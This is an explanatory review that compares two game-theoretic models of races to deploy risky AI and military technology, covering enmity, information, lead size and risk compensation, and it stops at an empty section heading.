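# Eoghan Stafford's race model compared with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice"

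## The starting point: "Racing to the Precipice"

A technology race is a contest to be first with a powerful invention. If the invention is dangerous, every racer has to choose between speed and care, and a careless winner can harm everybody, including the losers.

Two papers have put this choice into mathematical form. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published it as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, the year later authors usually cite. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. It is a working draft from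 November 2022, marked "preliminary". Stafford was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Trager taught political science at the University of California, Los Angeles. Dafoe was GovAI's founding director and, according to the Oxford Martin School, now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Both papers study when rivals cut corners on safety to win, and what makes their race more or less likely to end in disaster.

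Both answer it with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops, but would each rather sit with the other than sit alone at the favourite. Once both are in the same shop, neither gains by leaving. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. One friend misses out on their favourite shop, and racers can be in equilibrium while all of them run a risk that they would all like to see reduced.

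In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh classify the model in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) as static and Stafford's as dynamic. Players choose once in a static game, but in a dynamic game they choose repeatedly as conditions change, so they can wait, learn or respond to a rival.

Both papers centre on the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between a version of a technology that is more likely to win the race and one that is less likely to cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who during the Cold War authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, so that a breakdown in communications could not stop them from acting. The order also made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake.

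AI may not have this character. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, includes an objection from the policy researcher Miles Brundage to the book's version of the race. He argued that safety and capability may support each other if customers reward careful firms, or if useful systems need long and close work with people. He thought the model was too simple to fit reality well, and valuable mainly for testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

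### A race in one move

In the 2016 model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's precautions then determine the chance of disaster. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieved it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and measures how bad a rival's victory is. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who built on the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret e =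 0.4 to mean that a team regards another's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

A higher s slows a team down, but s is also the probability that the team avoids disaster if it wins. A team takes precautions only because a victory that ends in disaster is worth nothing to it.

Armstrong and colleagues interpret µ, the upper limit on capability, as the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point. If µ is 5, teams typically differ in capability by more than that, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, capabilities hardly differ, and a small cut in safety can move a team from last place to first.

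### When every team knows every capability

The public-information case, in which all teams can see each other's capabilities, is the easiest to solve. Only the two strongest teams matter. Here s₁ is the leader's safety, s₂ is the second team's, and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.

If the second team loses, it can expect (1 − e)s₁: the value of a rival's success, times the chance that the rival succeeds. If it wins, it can expect s₂. But to win it must make up the gap Δ, and its only means is to take fewer precautions than the leader, so s₂ has to be lower than s₁ − Δ. Overtaking stops being worthwhile at the point where the two prospects are equal, that is, where s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. Putting s₁ − Δ in place of s₂ gives

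s₁ − Δ = (1 − e)s₁, and therefore s₁ = Δ/e.

If the leader were any more careful than this, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it. Being less careful would add risk to a race the leader would win anyway. When Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

In an example with e = 0.6, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The second team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its expected payoff is 0.2 whether it loses or barely overtakes the leader. If the lead shrinks to 0.12, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. In a tie, no team takes any precautions and disaster is certain. A lead of 0.6 or more eliminates the risk.

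Other pairs of safety choices are also stable. For example, with e = 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the second team could take no precautions and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.3, if equal scores count as a win for the leader. Neither team would gain by changing its choice alone, yet the risk would be 70%. The formula Δ/e gives the safest of these equilibria, so its percentages are somewhat optimistic.

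### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They argue that this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew what money and talent they had but had little idea how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. In the other, each team knows only its own capability. The solutions are short when there are two teams.

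With no information, the teams are in identical positions, choose the same safety s, and each win half the time. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, it now runs ε more risk, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. But its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing to an equally careful rival. The loss and the gain are equal when s = µ/(2e).

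With private information, a team's safety depends on its own capability through the equilibrium rule s = c/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise, while strong teams expect to win and have more to protect. The more capable team always wins under this rule. The higher of two random capabilities averages two thirds of µ, so the overall risk can be calculated directly from that average as long as µ is no more than 1 + e.

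In the public case, we also have to average over all possible leads. The gap between two random capabilities averages µ/3, so the leader's safety averages µ/(3e) as long as µ is no more than e.

The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams at three settings.

| Enmity and importance of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
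| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 1/2 | about 0.78 | 2/3 |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | about 0.42 |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout the model. This result surprised them, and they class it as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. The result holds only on average. At e = 1 and µ = 1, one public race in four has a lead above 0.5 and is safer than a race run in ignorance, but the close races are so much more dangerous that public races are riskier overall.

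Neither private nor public information is always safer. Lower enmity helps most when everything is public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety in the public case, Δ/e, but raises safety under private information, c/(1 + e), by only a third. This is why the public case is safer in the second row. When capability matters a great deal, private information is safer. With private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every team is weak. In a public race, the winner takes risks whenever the top two teams are close. As µ grows, the probability that every team is weak shrinks like 1/µⁿ, much faster than the probability that the top two are close, which shrinks like 1/µ.

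### What raises the risk and what lowers it

Raising µ lowers the risk in all three cases. Near µ = 0, where capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is that nobody takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, because it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward.

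Lower enmity also always reduces the risk. With two teams, public information and µ = 0.5, the risk is 83% at e = 1 and 67% at e = 0.5. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman see more room for action here, through building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They would encourage teams to share what they know where capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret where capability matters a lot or enmity is high. But they concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity.

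More teams usually mean more danger. At e = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% with no information, and from 67% to 83% with public information. More teams can reduce the risk only when information is private. In that case, at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when µ = 5. The risk falls at µ = 5 because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. As a policy, Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams. They argue that splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could be kept from remembering each other's capabilities.

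These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, some of them strong, rather than from data about real laboratories. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) acknowledge this in the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, where they recommend the findings as a guide to safer development only "should these results persist in more realistic models". The 2013 report lists some ways to make the model more realistic, including less precise information about capability, enmity that differs between pairs of teams, and uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes. The list doesn't mention relaxing the assumption that the highest score is certain to win, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later did in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

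The same list includes a dynamic process, in place of "rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". This omission matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. Armstrong and colleagues explain that real teams would reach equilibrium step by step, as one team lowers its precautions slightly, the others respond, and precautions keep falling. But their mathematical model is static, so no team in it can pause, catch up or learn to make the technology safer. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a companion study of technology sharing, point out that a static model cannot address how the racers' incentives change as the race goes on, or whether the threat of renewed racing could sustain an agreement.

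"Racing to the Precipice" also leaves aside enmity above 1, which would mean that teams prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

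## Stafford's model and the literatures it draws on

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a race can last for many periods, and a state that dislikes its current options can wait for better ones. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, which goes to the first to deploy a particular technology successfully. For example, a state might mass-produce a new autonomous drone and threaten its rival with it, or attack the rival's banks with a new cyberweapon. Stafford and colleagues use "implementation" to mean designing, building and trying to use a version of the technology.

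### One period of the race

Each state starts the period with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. The two then choose at the same time. Each can wait or implement a version whose capability level is no higher than its own knowledge level. Full implementation means using the most capable version the state can build, and partial implementation means using a version one level below that.

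Full implementation causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and partial implementation with a smaller probability, δ₁. An attempt can also fizzle, bringing neither victory nor disaster, with probability σ₁ for the level 1 version and a smaller probability, σ₂, for the level 2 version. Otherwise the state wins, so a state with level 2 knowledge wins with probability 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ under full implementation and 1 − σ₁ − δ₁ under partial implementation. Stafford and colleagues only consider values that make full implementation more likely to win, because otherwise there would be no tradeoff between safety and performance.

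In one of their charts they set σ₁ at 0.5, σ₂ at 0.05 and δ₁ at 0.05, and let δ₀ vary. With δ₀ at 0.25, a state that gets a shot at winning faces these chances:

| Knowledge and choice | Win | Disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, full implementation | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Level 2, partial implementation | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Level 1, full implementation | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Deploying a level 1 version ends the race half the time, whichever state deploys it. When it does, the deploying state wins nine times out of ten if it has level 2 knowledge, but only five times out of ten if it has level 1 knowledge. Stafford and colleagues picture the more knowledgeable state as using a more sophisticated design that is as powerful as the other state's but safer.

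If both states implement, the one with the more capable version tries first, and the other gets to try only if that attempt fizzles. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides who goes first. So a leader that implements fully lets a level 1 rival try only 5% of the time, while a leader that implements partially has only an even chance of going first against that rival.

A win or a disaster ends the race. If neither happens, each state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, independently of the other, and a new period begins. In the same chart, α is 0.25, so gaining a level takes four periods on average.

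A state at level 3 has mastered the technology. It can't fail or cause a disaster, so it moves first, deploys its best version and wins. If both states are at level 3, the coin toss decides the winner. The danger is over once either state reaches that level, which gives both a reason to hold off deploying until then. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version of the model without a safe level and report largely similar results.

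### The payoffs, and what the states do

In Stafford's model, the winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. In the 2016 model, Armstrong and colleagues gave these outcomes the values 1, 1 − e and 0. Subtracting 1 from each gives Stafford's values. Lowering every outcome by the same amount doesn't change anyone's choices, and enmity means the same thing in both models. A player whose rival is otherwise certain to succeed would accept any risk of disaster below e if taking that risk would let it win, so at e = 0.3 it would accept any risk below 30%.

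Stafford and colleagues narrow the range slightly by requiring e to be less than 1, which excludes the case where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. They also add a payoff for a race that never ends, worse than winning and better than losing, but it doesn't affect the results because a state that reaches level 3 always finishes the race.

Stafford and colleagues predict behaviour by looking for Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each state's choice depends only on the current knowledge levels and neither state could do better by choosing differently at any point in the race. A state therefore can't reward a rival's past restraint or punish a broken promise. They chose this approach to study how material conditions, such as the harm from losing, affect the race. They also assume that both states follow the same strategy and don't randomise.

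Suppose, for example, that the two states are tied at level 2 knowledge, enmity is 0.3, and the other values are those above. If both waited until one of them reached level 3, no disaster could occur and each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of −0.15. If one state instead implements partially for a single period while the other waits, it wins with probability 0.45, causes a disaster with probability 0.05, and is otherwise back where it started. Its expected payoff is −0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.125, which is better than −0.15, so waiting together is not an equilibrium.

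In equilibrium, both states implement partially in every period, and each has an expected payoff of about −0.22. Both would be better off if both waited, but neither can count on the other to do so. Each attempt has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but the overall risk is about 8.7% because a period can contain two attempts and the race can last several periods.

Some parameter values allow several equilibria. Stafford and colleagues then report the one with the lowest overall disaster risk, so their results describe a best case. Real rivals could easily end up in a worse equilibrium. They calculate that the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to. The formula for races with public information in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) also describes a best case.

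### Which assumptions change

The two models treat safety in much the same way. In "Racing to the Precipice", a team's precautions are the part of its capability that it doesn't use to win. In Stafford's model, this corresponds to the difference between what a state knows and the capability level it deploys. In both models, holding back makes both a disaster and a win less likely. Most of the assumptions around this choice are different.

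In the 2016 model, a team can't put off its attempt. Someone will build the AI, and the teams only decide how carefully. In Stafford's model, a state can leave the technology alone. Neither research nor delay in itself reduces a state's payoff, so the only drawback of waiting is that the rival might win or cause a disaster in the meantime. A state can therefore have a reason to deploy a risky technology so as to end the race before a reckless rival gets its chance, a motive absent from the 2016 model. But the main results don't depend on this motive, since Stafford and colleagues find that they also hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

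In "Racing to the Precipice", a team's capability is a single random draw that never changes. In Stafford's model, waiting is useful because knowledge grows, and a state can use what it learns either to deploy a more powerful version of its AI or to deploy the same capability more safely. Stafford and colleagues quote a RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who argue that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, during a "break-in period". But states in the model can't control how fast they learn. They can't spend more on research, or choose between safety and performance research.

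In Stafford's model, a laggard can also win, either because the leader waited or because the leader's attempt fizzled, and it can catch up or move ahead between periods. In the 2016 model, the team with the highest score always wins, and when capabilities are public the leader makes sure of victory by taking no more precautions than its lead allows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, summarising their own extension of the 2016 model on the Effective Altruism Forum, call it unrealistic to assume that the more capable side wins for sure. In their example, Soviet scientists had already discovered that graphite would work as a neutron moderator, but Enrico Fermi was the first to use it as one.

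The same summary criticises the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. In "Racing to the Precipice", the first team to build an AI wins even if that AI is disastrous, so each race contains a single dangerous attempt. In Stafford's model, both states can make attempts, and a weak state can cause a disaster in a race that it would probably have lost. With the values in the table, if the leader implements partially and the laggard fully, the chance of a disaster in that period is 22.5%, and the laggard accounts for five sixths of it.

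Stafford's states always know each other's knowledge levels, so the model can't be used to study whether secrecy would make a race safer, a central question in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that real rivals know this much, noting that the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bioweapons programme both operated in great secrecy. This is a serious limitation for a model of military technology. Stafford's states are still uncertain whether an attempt will succeed and when the next advance will come.

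The change from teams to states affects the interpretation more than the mathematics. A disaster can now be an accidental war or the theft of a weapon by terrorists, as well as an AI that escapes control. An attempt can also fizzle for political reasons, for example because leaders underestimated their opponent's resolve. But the equations are not specific to governments. Stafford and colleagues suggest that competing technology firms face similar pressures, and they extend the model to three or more players.

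### In what sense the model builds on the 2016 paper

The reference list of the November 2022 draft doesn't include "Racing to the Precipice". Stafford and Trager knew the paper, since they had cited it in "The IAEA Solution" four months earlier, but the draft presents its model as building on other work.

Stafford's model builds loosely on the 2016 model in "Racing to the Precipice", sharing its scale of payoffs and its idea of safety as unused capability. No choice of values turns Stafford's model into the 2016 one, because its states can always wait and have only a few capability levels to choose from. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, contains the 2016 model as a special case. They added a measure of how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning, and as this measure grows without limit, their contest becomes the 2016 one.

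The paper exists in more than one version, and no journal appears to have published it. Emery-Xu and colleagues list a 2021 version titled "International Strategic Dynamics of Technology Races With Safety-Performance Tradeoffs", and Stafford and colleagues use a similar subtitle on GovAI's website, with essentially the same abstract as the 2022 draft. The draft's title page has a request not to cite it without permission. Its proofs are in supplementary appendices that the posted file doesn't include, so readers can recompute individual cases, such as the tie above, but can't check the general proofs. Some of the broader findings rest on numerical calculations instead of proofs.

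### Arms races and patent races

The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the model as a combination of two traditions. The literature on nuclear arms races supplies the security dilemma, in which states have to balance their power over rivals against the danger of a catastrophe. The model's treatment of uncertainty and the advantage of moving first comes from the literature on patent and innovation races. Stafford and colleagues describe the model the same way.

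Stafford and colleagues find that most arms-race models, including those of Robert Powell and of Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, have no variable for how arms build up over time. James Fearon's 2011 model does track accumulated arms, but each state's arming has a predictable result. Stafford and colleagues keep the growing stock but make it a stock of knowledge that grows at random times. They also follow Fearon, and Jackson and Morelli, in focusing on Markov-perfect equilibria.

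Stafford and colleagues discuss Powell's idea of a "costly peace" but do not build it into their model. In a costly peace, competing without fighting becomes so expensive that a state prefers to force an end to the contest. In a technology race, this could mean deploying a dangerous system just to stop paying for research. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare because states would usually turn to other technologies first. They also could not easily identify a historical case in which research alone made competition unaffordable.

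The patent-race literature also moved from static to dynamic models. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, each firm in the early models made a single investment decision. Later models let firms watch each other's progress and respond, which allowed economists to study how firms overtake each other and why those that fall behind become discouraged. In those models, research didn't expose everyone to a common disaster.

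Stafford and colleagues take the uncertain timing of discoveries from this tradition, citing Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers. Like Suzanne Scotchmer and Jerry Green, who found that a large gap can discourage the player who is behind, they track each player's progress. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, examine the same problem from the point of view of someone running an innovation contest. Participants learn from their rivals' progress whether a project is feasible, but seeing that progress can also make those who are behind try less hard.

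A contest organiser loses out when a competitor that has fallen behind gives up, but in a race for a dangerous technology, that leaves one less source of disaster. In much of the patent literature, the waste is the money society loses when firms spend it on races they don't win, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it is the harm to both sides when someone deploys a technology too early. Their main addition is the choice between waiting for safer technology and cutting corners now.

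### "The IAEA Solution"

The explicit contrast with the 2016 paper is in the companion study from July 2022, where Stafford and Trager place that paper among "static models with finite, known endpoints". They object that real arms competition has no fixed length, and that how long it lasts depends partly on what the rivals do. Games that repeat the same contest let players punish a broken promise, but they don't let knowledge accumulate from one round to the next. Fearon's 2011 model allows accumulation, but he used Markov-perfect equilibria, which rule out punishment. "Safety Not Guaranteed" has the same limitation, so it can show what rivals do without an agreement, but not which agreements would last.

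Stafford and Trager also question the finding that information makes races more dangerous. In their view, the harm in the 2016 model comes from knowing exactly what it takes to outdo a rival, combined with the assumption that doing slightly more guarantees the whole prize, and not directly from knowing who is ahead. They argue that AI developers don't know exactly what it would take to outdo a rival as long as nobody knows what transformative AI requires. In a dynamic model, information can even help, because rivals need it to notice and punish cheating.

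In their own model, two states pay for research, and each discovery might be transformative AI. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. The study takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. In a similar bargain, the leader shares one piece of older knowledge whenever it makes a discovery, and the laggard does no research. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently.

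The size of the gap can decide whether the bargain holds. In one example, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, because the laggard would rather race when the lead is one, and the leader would rather stop sharing when it is three or more. Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing works. The gap keeps growing until the leader no longer needs to pay, and the laggard refuses the deal because it can foresee this. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays credible.

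Stafford and Trager compare this bargain with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear assistance to states that gave up nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Some studies find that states receiving such assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* page lists Stafford and Trager's paper as a journal article, but the posted file is another preliminary draft. The paper's model does not include a choice between advancing quickly and advancing safely, which they leave to future work.

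## Where the two models' predictions agree and differ

### Enmity

In both models, more enmity never makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues can show this from their formulas. Stafford and colleagues report it as a robust pattern in their calculations, not as a numbered proposition, and point out that most other parameters can raise or lower the risk, depending on the values of the rest.

Changes in enmity can affect behaviour gradually in the 2016 model, but only in jumps in Stafford's. A leader in the 2016 model can adjust its precautions by any amount, so if it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, every cut in enmity makes it a little more careful until it is completely safe. In Stafford's model, a state below level 3 can only wait, implement partially or implement fully, so a change in enmity matters only if it makes the state switch options.

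Stafford and colleagues' first two charts cover a race in which one state starts ahead, with enmity at 0.3 in one chart and 0.6 in the other. If full implementation carries a 25% risk of disaster, solving the game at the charts' other settings gives an overall disaster risk of 3.7% at the lower enmity, because neither state deploys anything unless the laggard catches up. At the higher enmity, both states implement fully from the start and the risk is about 27%. Raising enmity to 0.9 does not increase the risk further, since both states are already taking the largest risk they can. For the same reason, a modest reduction in enmity between very hostile rivals might not lower the risk.

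### A close race or a clear lead

In the public-information case of the 2016 model, a narrower lead is always at least as dangerous as a wider one. Stafford and colleagues' answer, in their Proposition 2, depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, e(1 − σ1):

- If the product is no more than 2δ1, neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk.
- If it lies between 2δ1 and a higher threshold, τ, a tie is riskier than a gap.
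- If it is above τ, a gap is riskier than a tie.

They prove this when the risk of partial implementation (δ1) is low enough, the risk of full implementation (δ0) is intermediate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. The threshold τ lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The calculations show a similar pattern for many other values, provided full implementation isn't too much riskier than partial implementation and the level 2 technology works reasonably well.

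The lower bound comes from the choice two tied states face at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each expects −e/2. A state that instead implements partially for one period expects −δ1 − σ1e/2, which is better only if e(1 − σ1) is greater than 2δ1.

A laggard makes a similar calculation and faces a higher risk, δ0 rather than δ1, because it can only implement at the limit of its knowledge. But it also has more to gain from a gamble, because it expects to lose. If defeat is almost certain, waiting is worth about −e, and deploying is better when e(1 − σ1) exceeds roughly δ0.

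Stafford and colleagues' third chart has δ0 at 0.11, δ1 at 0.01, σ2 at 0.75 and α at 0.01. The chart indicates whether the gap or the tie is riskier, but not by how much. Solving the game at these settings gives the sizes:

| Enmity | Low-tech performance | Product | Overall risk from a gap | Overall risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.022 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
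| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.133 | 41% | 6.8% |

With δ1 at 0.01, the product has to exceed 0.02 before anyone takes a risk. At an enmity of 0.18, the leader waits, and half the time it reaches level 3 before the laggard catches up. At 0.5, the leader implements partially whether or not the laggard has caught up, so a tie raises the risk by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. At 0.95, the laggard deploys too. Its attempt has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a gamble worth taking only if it regards defeat as nearly as bad as a disaster. If it caught up, it could deploy a version just as powerful with a 1% risk.

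Stafford's model and "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) disagree because they treat the laggard differently. When information is public in "Racing to the Precipice", the laggard only threatens to overtake, and all the danger comes from the leader cutting safety to stay ahead. In Stafford's model, the laggard may itself deploy something it understands poorly, and catching up gives it a better option. The leader may also take more risk to pre-empt the laggard.

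In Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger comes from rivals that are behind but still have a chance of winning. A rival so far behind that its technology hardly works has no reason to gamble, and they find that the risk is often lowest then. They compare the dangerous rivals to runners who can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level don't want to risk being caught, and those far back give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), as its title indicates, reports a similar tendency in human participants.

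A tie in Proposition 2 means that both states have level 2 knowledge, so a tied race is also more advanced than one with a gap. Two states tied at level 1 would have no safer version to fall back on. The proposition therefore supports the claim that a laggard may become less dangerous by learning more, but it does not show that an even race is safer than an uneven one at the same overall level of knowledge.

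### Making the technology safer

In Proposition 1, Stafford and colleagues show that the overall risk can rise when the most powerful version a state can build becomes less likely to cause a disaster. In a tied race, if low-tech performance is in an intermediate range and partial implementation is safe enough, there is a threshold for δ0, the probability that the most powerful version causes a disaster. Above the threshold, the states avoid full implementation and the overall risk stays constant. Just below it, they switch to full implementation and the risk jumps, falling again only if δ0 falls further. The proof covers ties, but calculations over a wide range of values show the same pattern in races with a gap.

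The first chart shows an example with a gap and an enmity of 0.3, where the thresholds are roughly 20% and 17%. The table gives the outcome at four levels of risk, again calculated by solving the game at the chart's settings.

| Risk of full implementation | Leader | Laggard | Both, if tied | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.7% |
| 18% | Partial | Waits | Full | 9.4% |
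| 16% | Full | Full | Full | 17% |
| 6% | Full | Full | Full | 6.4% |

The leader behaves differently in the first two rows even though partial implementation carries a 5% risk in both. Stafford and colleagues explain that the leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen in a tie. It can wait and let the laggard catch up if a tie would lead only to partial implementation, but once it expects full implementation, it tries to win before a tie occurs.

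In this example, even cutting the risk of full implementation to 6% leaves the race more dangerous than it was at 25%. But the result depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.6, both states implement fully even when that risk is 25%, so cutting it to 16% lowers the overall risk from 27% to 17%. At an enmity of 0.3, the same cut raises the overall risk from 3.7% to 17%. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when the rivals are already reckless.

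The 2016 model has no counterpart to this finding. It uses s for both a team's precautions and its chance of avoiding disaster, so it can't represent the technology becoming less dangerous at a given level of precaution. The closest parameter is µ, the importance of capability, and raising it never increases the risk of disaster.

### How likely is a net increase in risk?

Stafford and Dafoe also worked on the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, in which this increase looks much less likely. They wrote a working paper on it with Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu in August 2022. The group Modeling Cooperation then worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive web app.

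In the SPT model, companies choose a point on a curve showing the highest performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, and companies respond by moving along the new curve towards higher performance. This is risk compensation, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares it to the use of seat belts and bicycle helmets, where people usually give up only part of the safety gained. Competition can make companies give up all of it. But according to a footnote, total risk would rise above its starting point only under two restrictive assumptions, that the improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines the winner. The footnote calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

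This caveat weakens the case for treating Proposition 1 as a forecast. Stafford's states choose between only a few versions of the technology, so a tiny improvement can lead them to use a far riskier one, and this probably explains some of the sudden increase in risk. But a net increase can occur even without such limited options or a rival. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell analyses a single AI lab that can choose any level of capability. He finds that safety work can raise the chance of a catastrophe if the lab would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, and if fear of one is keeping it well below the capability it would otherwise choose. He observes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

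Trammell still thinks risk compensation is usually only partial. Measured safety efforts generally have some of their intended effect, and users take time to adjust. He also suspects that AI labs weren't holding back much when he wrote and so had little room to compensate, although he thought this could change. Modeling Cooperation similarly says that, in the SPT model, safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are already at a "performance boundary", where going further is prohibitively costly. This matches Stafford and colleagues' finding for states that already implement fully.

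Fudenberg and Koh obtain a similar result for firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which advances at a steady rate. If the danger above the threshold is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep to the threshold, and if it is high, racing is not an equilibrium. So danger encourages restraint, as it does in Proposition 1. Faster progress in safety also encourages restraint, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. Whether safety research backfires may therefore depend on whether it makes reckless deployment less dangerous, which weakens the reason to wait, or makes safe deployment possible sooner, which strengthens it.

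### More racers

Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams increase the risk except in some races with private information. Stafford and colleagues offer no such general result. They extend their model to three or more players and find that both propositions still hold, but they mainly use the extension to compare different kinds of gap. With three players, a race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Stafford and colleagues support these comparisons with numerical examples.

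They suspect that extra players would make an open race, in which rivals know each other's secrets, more dangerous. Two tied rivals may hold back because each has a good chance of winning with a safe technology, and that chance shrinks as others join. The derivation of the 2δ1 bound supports this suspicion. If n tied states wait, each wins with probability 1/n and has an expected payoff of −e(n − 1)/n. One partial implementation is then worthwhile if e(1 − σ1) exceeds δ1 × n/(n − 1), a threshold of 2δ1 for two states and 1.5δ1 for three. At the third chart's settings, with low-tech performance at 0.12, adding a third state lowers the highest enmity at which tied states all wait from about 0.17 to 0.125.

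Newer models mostly agree that having more competitors increases the danger, but for different reasons. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that an industry has a fixed pool of resources and find that dividing it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the case where each additional lab adds its own hazard. Labs may then put less effort into research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calibrates.

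### Other versions of Stafford's model

Both propositions hold even when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, because each state still wants to avoid losing. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

In the version without a safe level, once a state reaches level 3, the overall risk still rises and then falls as full implementation becomes more dangerous. This version also allows a gap of two levels. When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, a large gap is more dangerous than either a small gap or a tie. When either is low, a large gap is the safest. The results therefore do not depend on assuming that finishing the race is perfectly safe.

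### What the authors recommend

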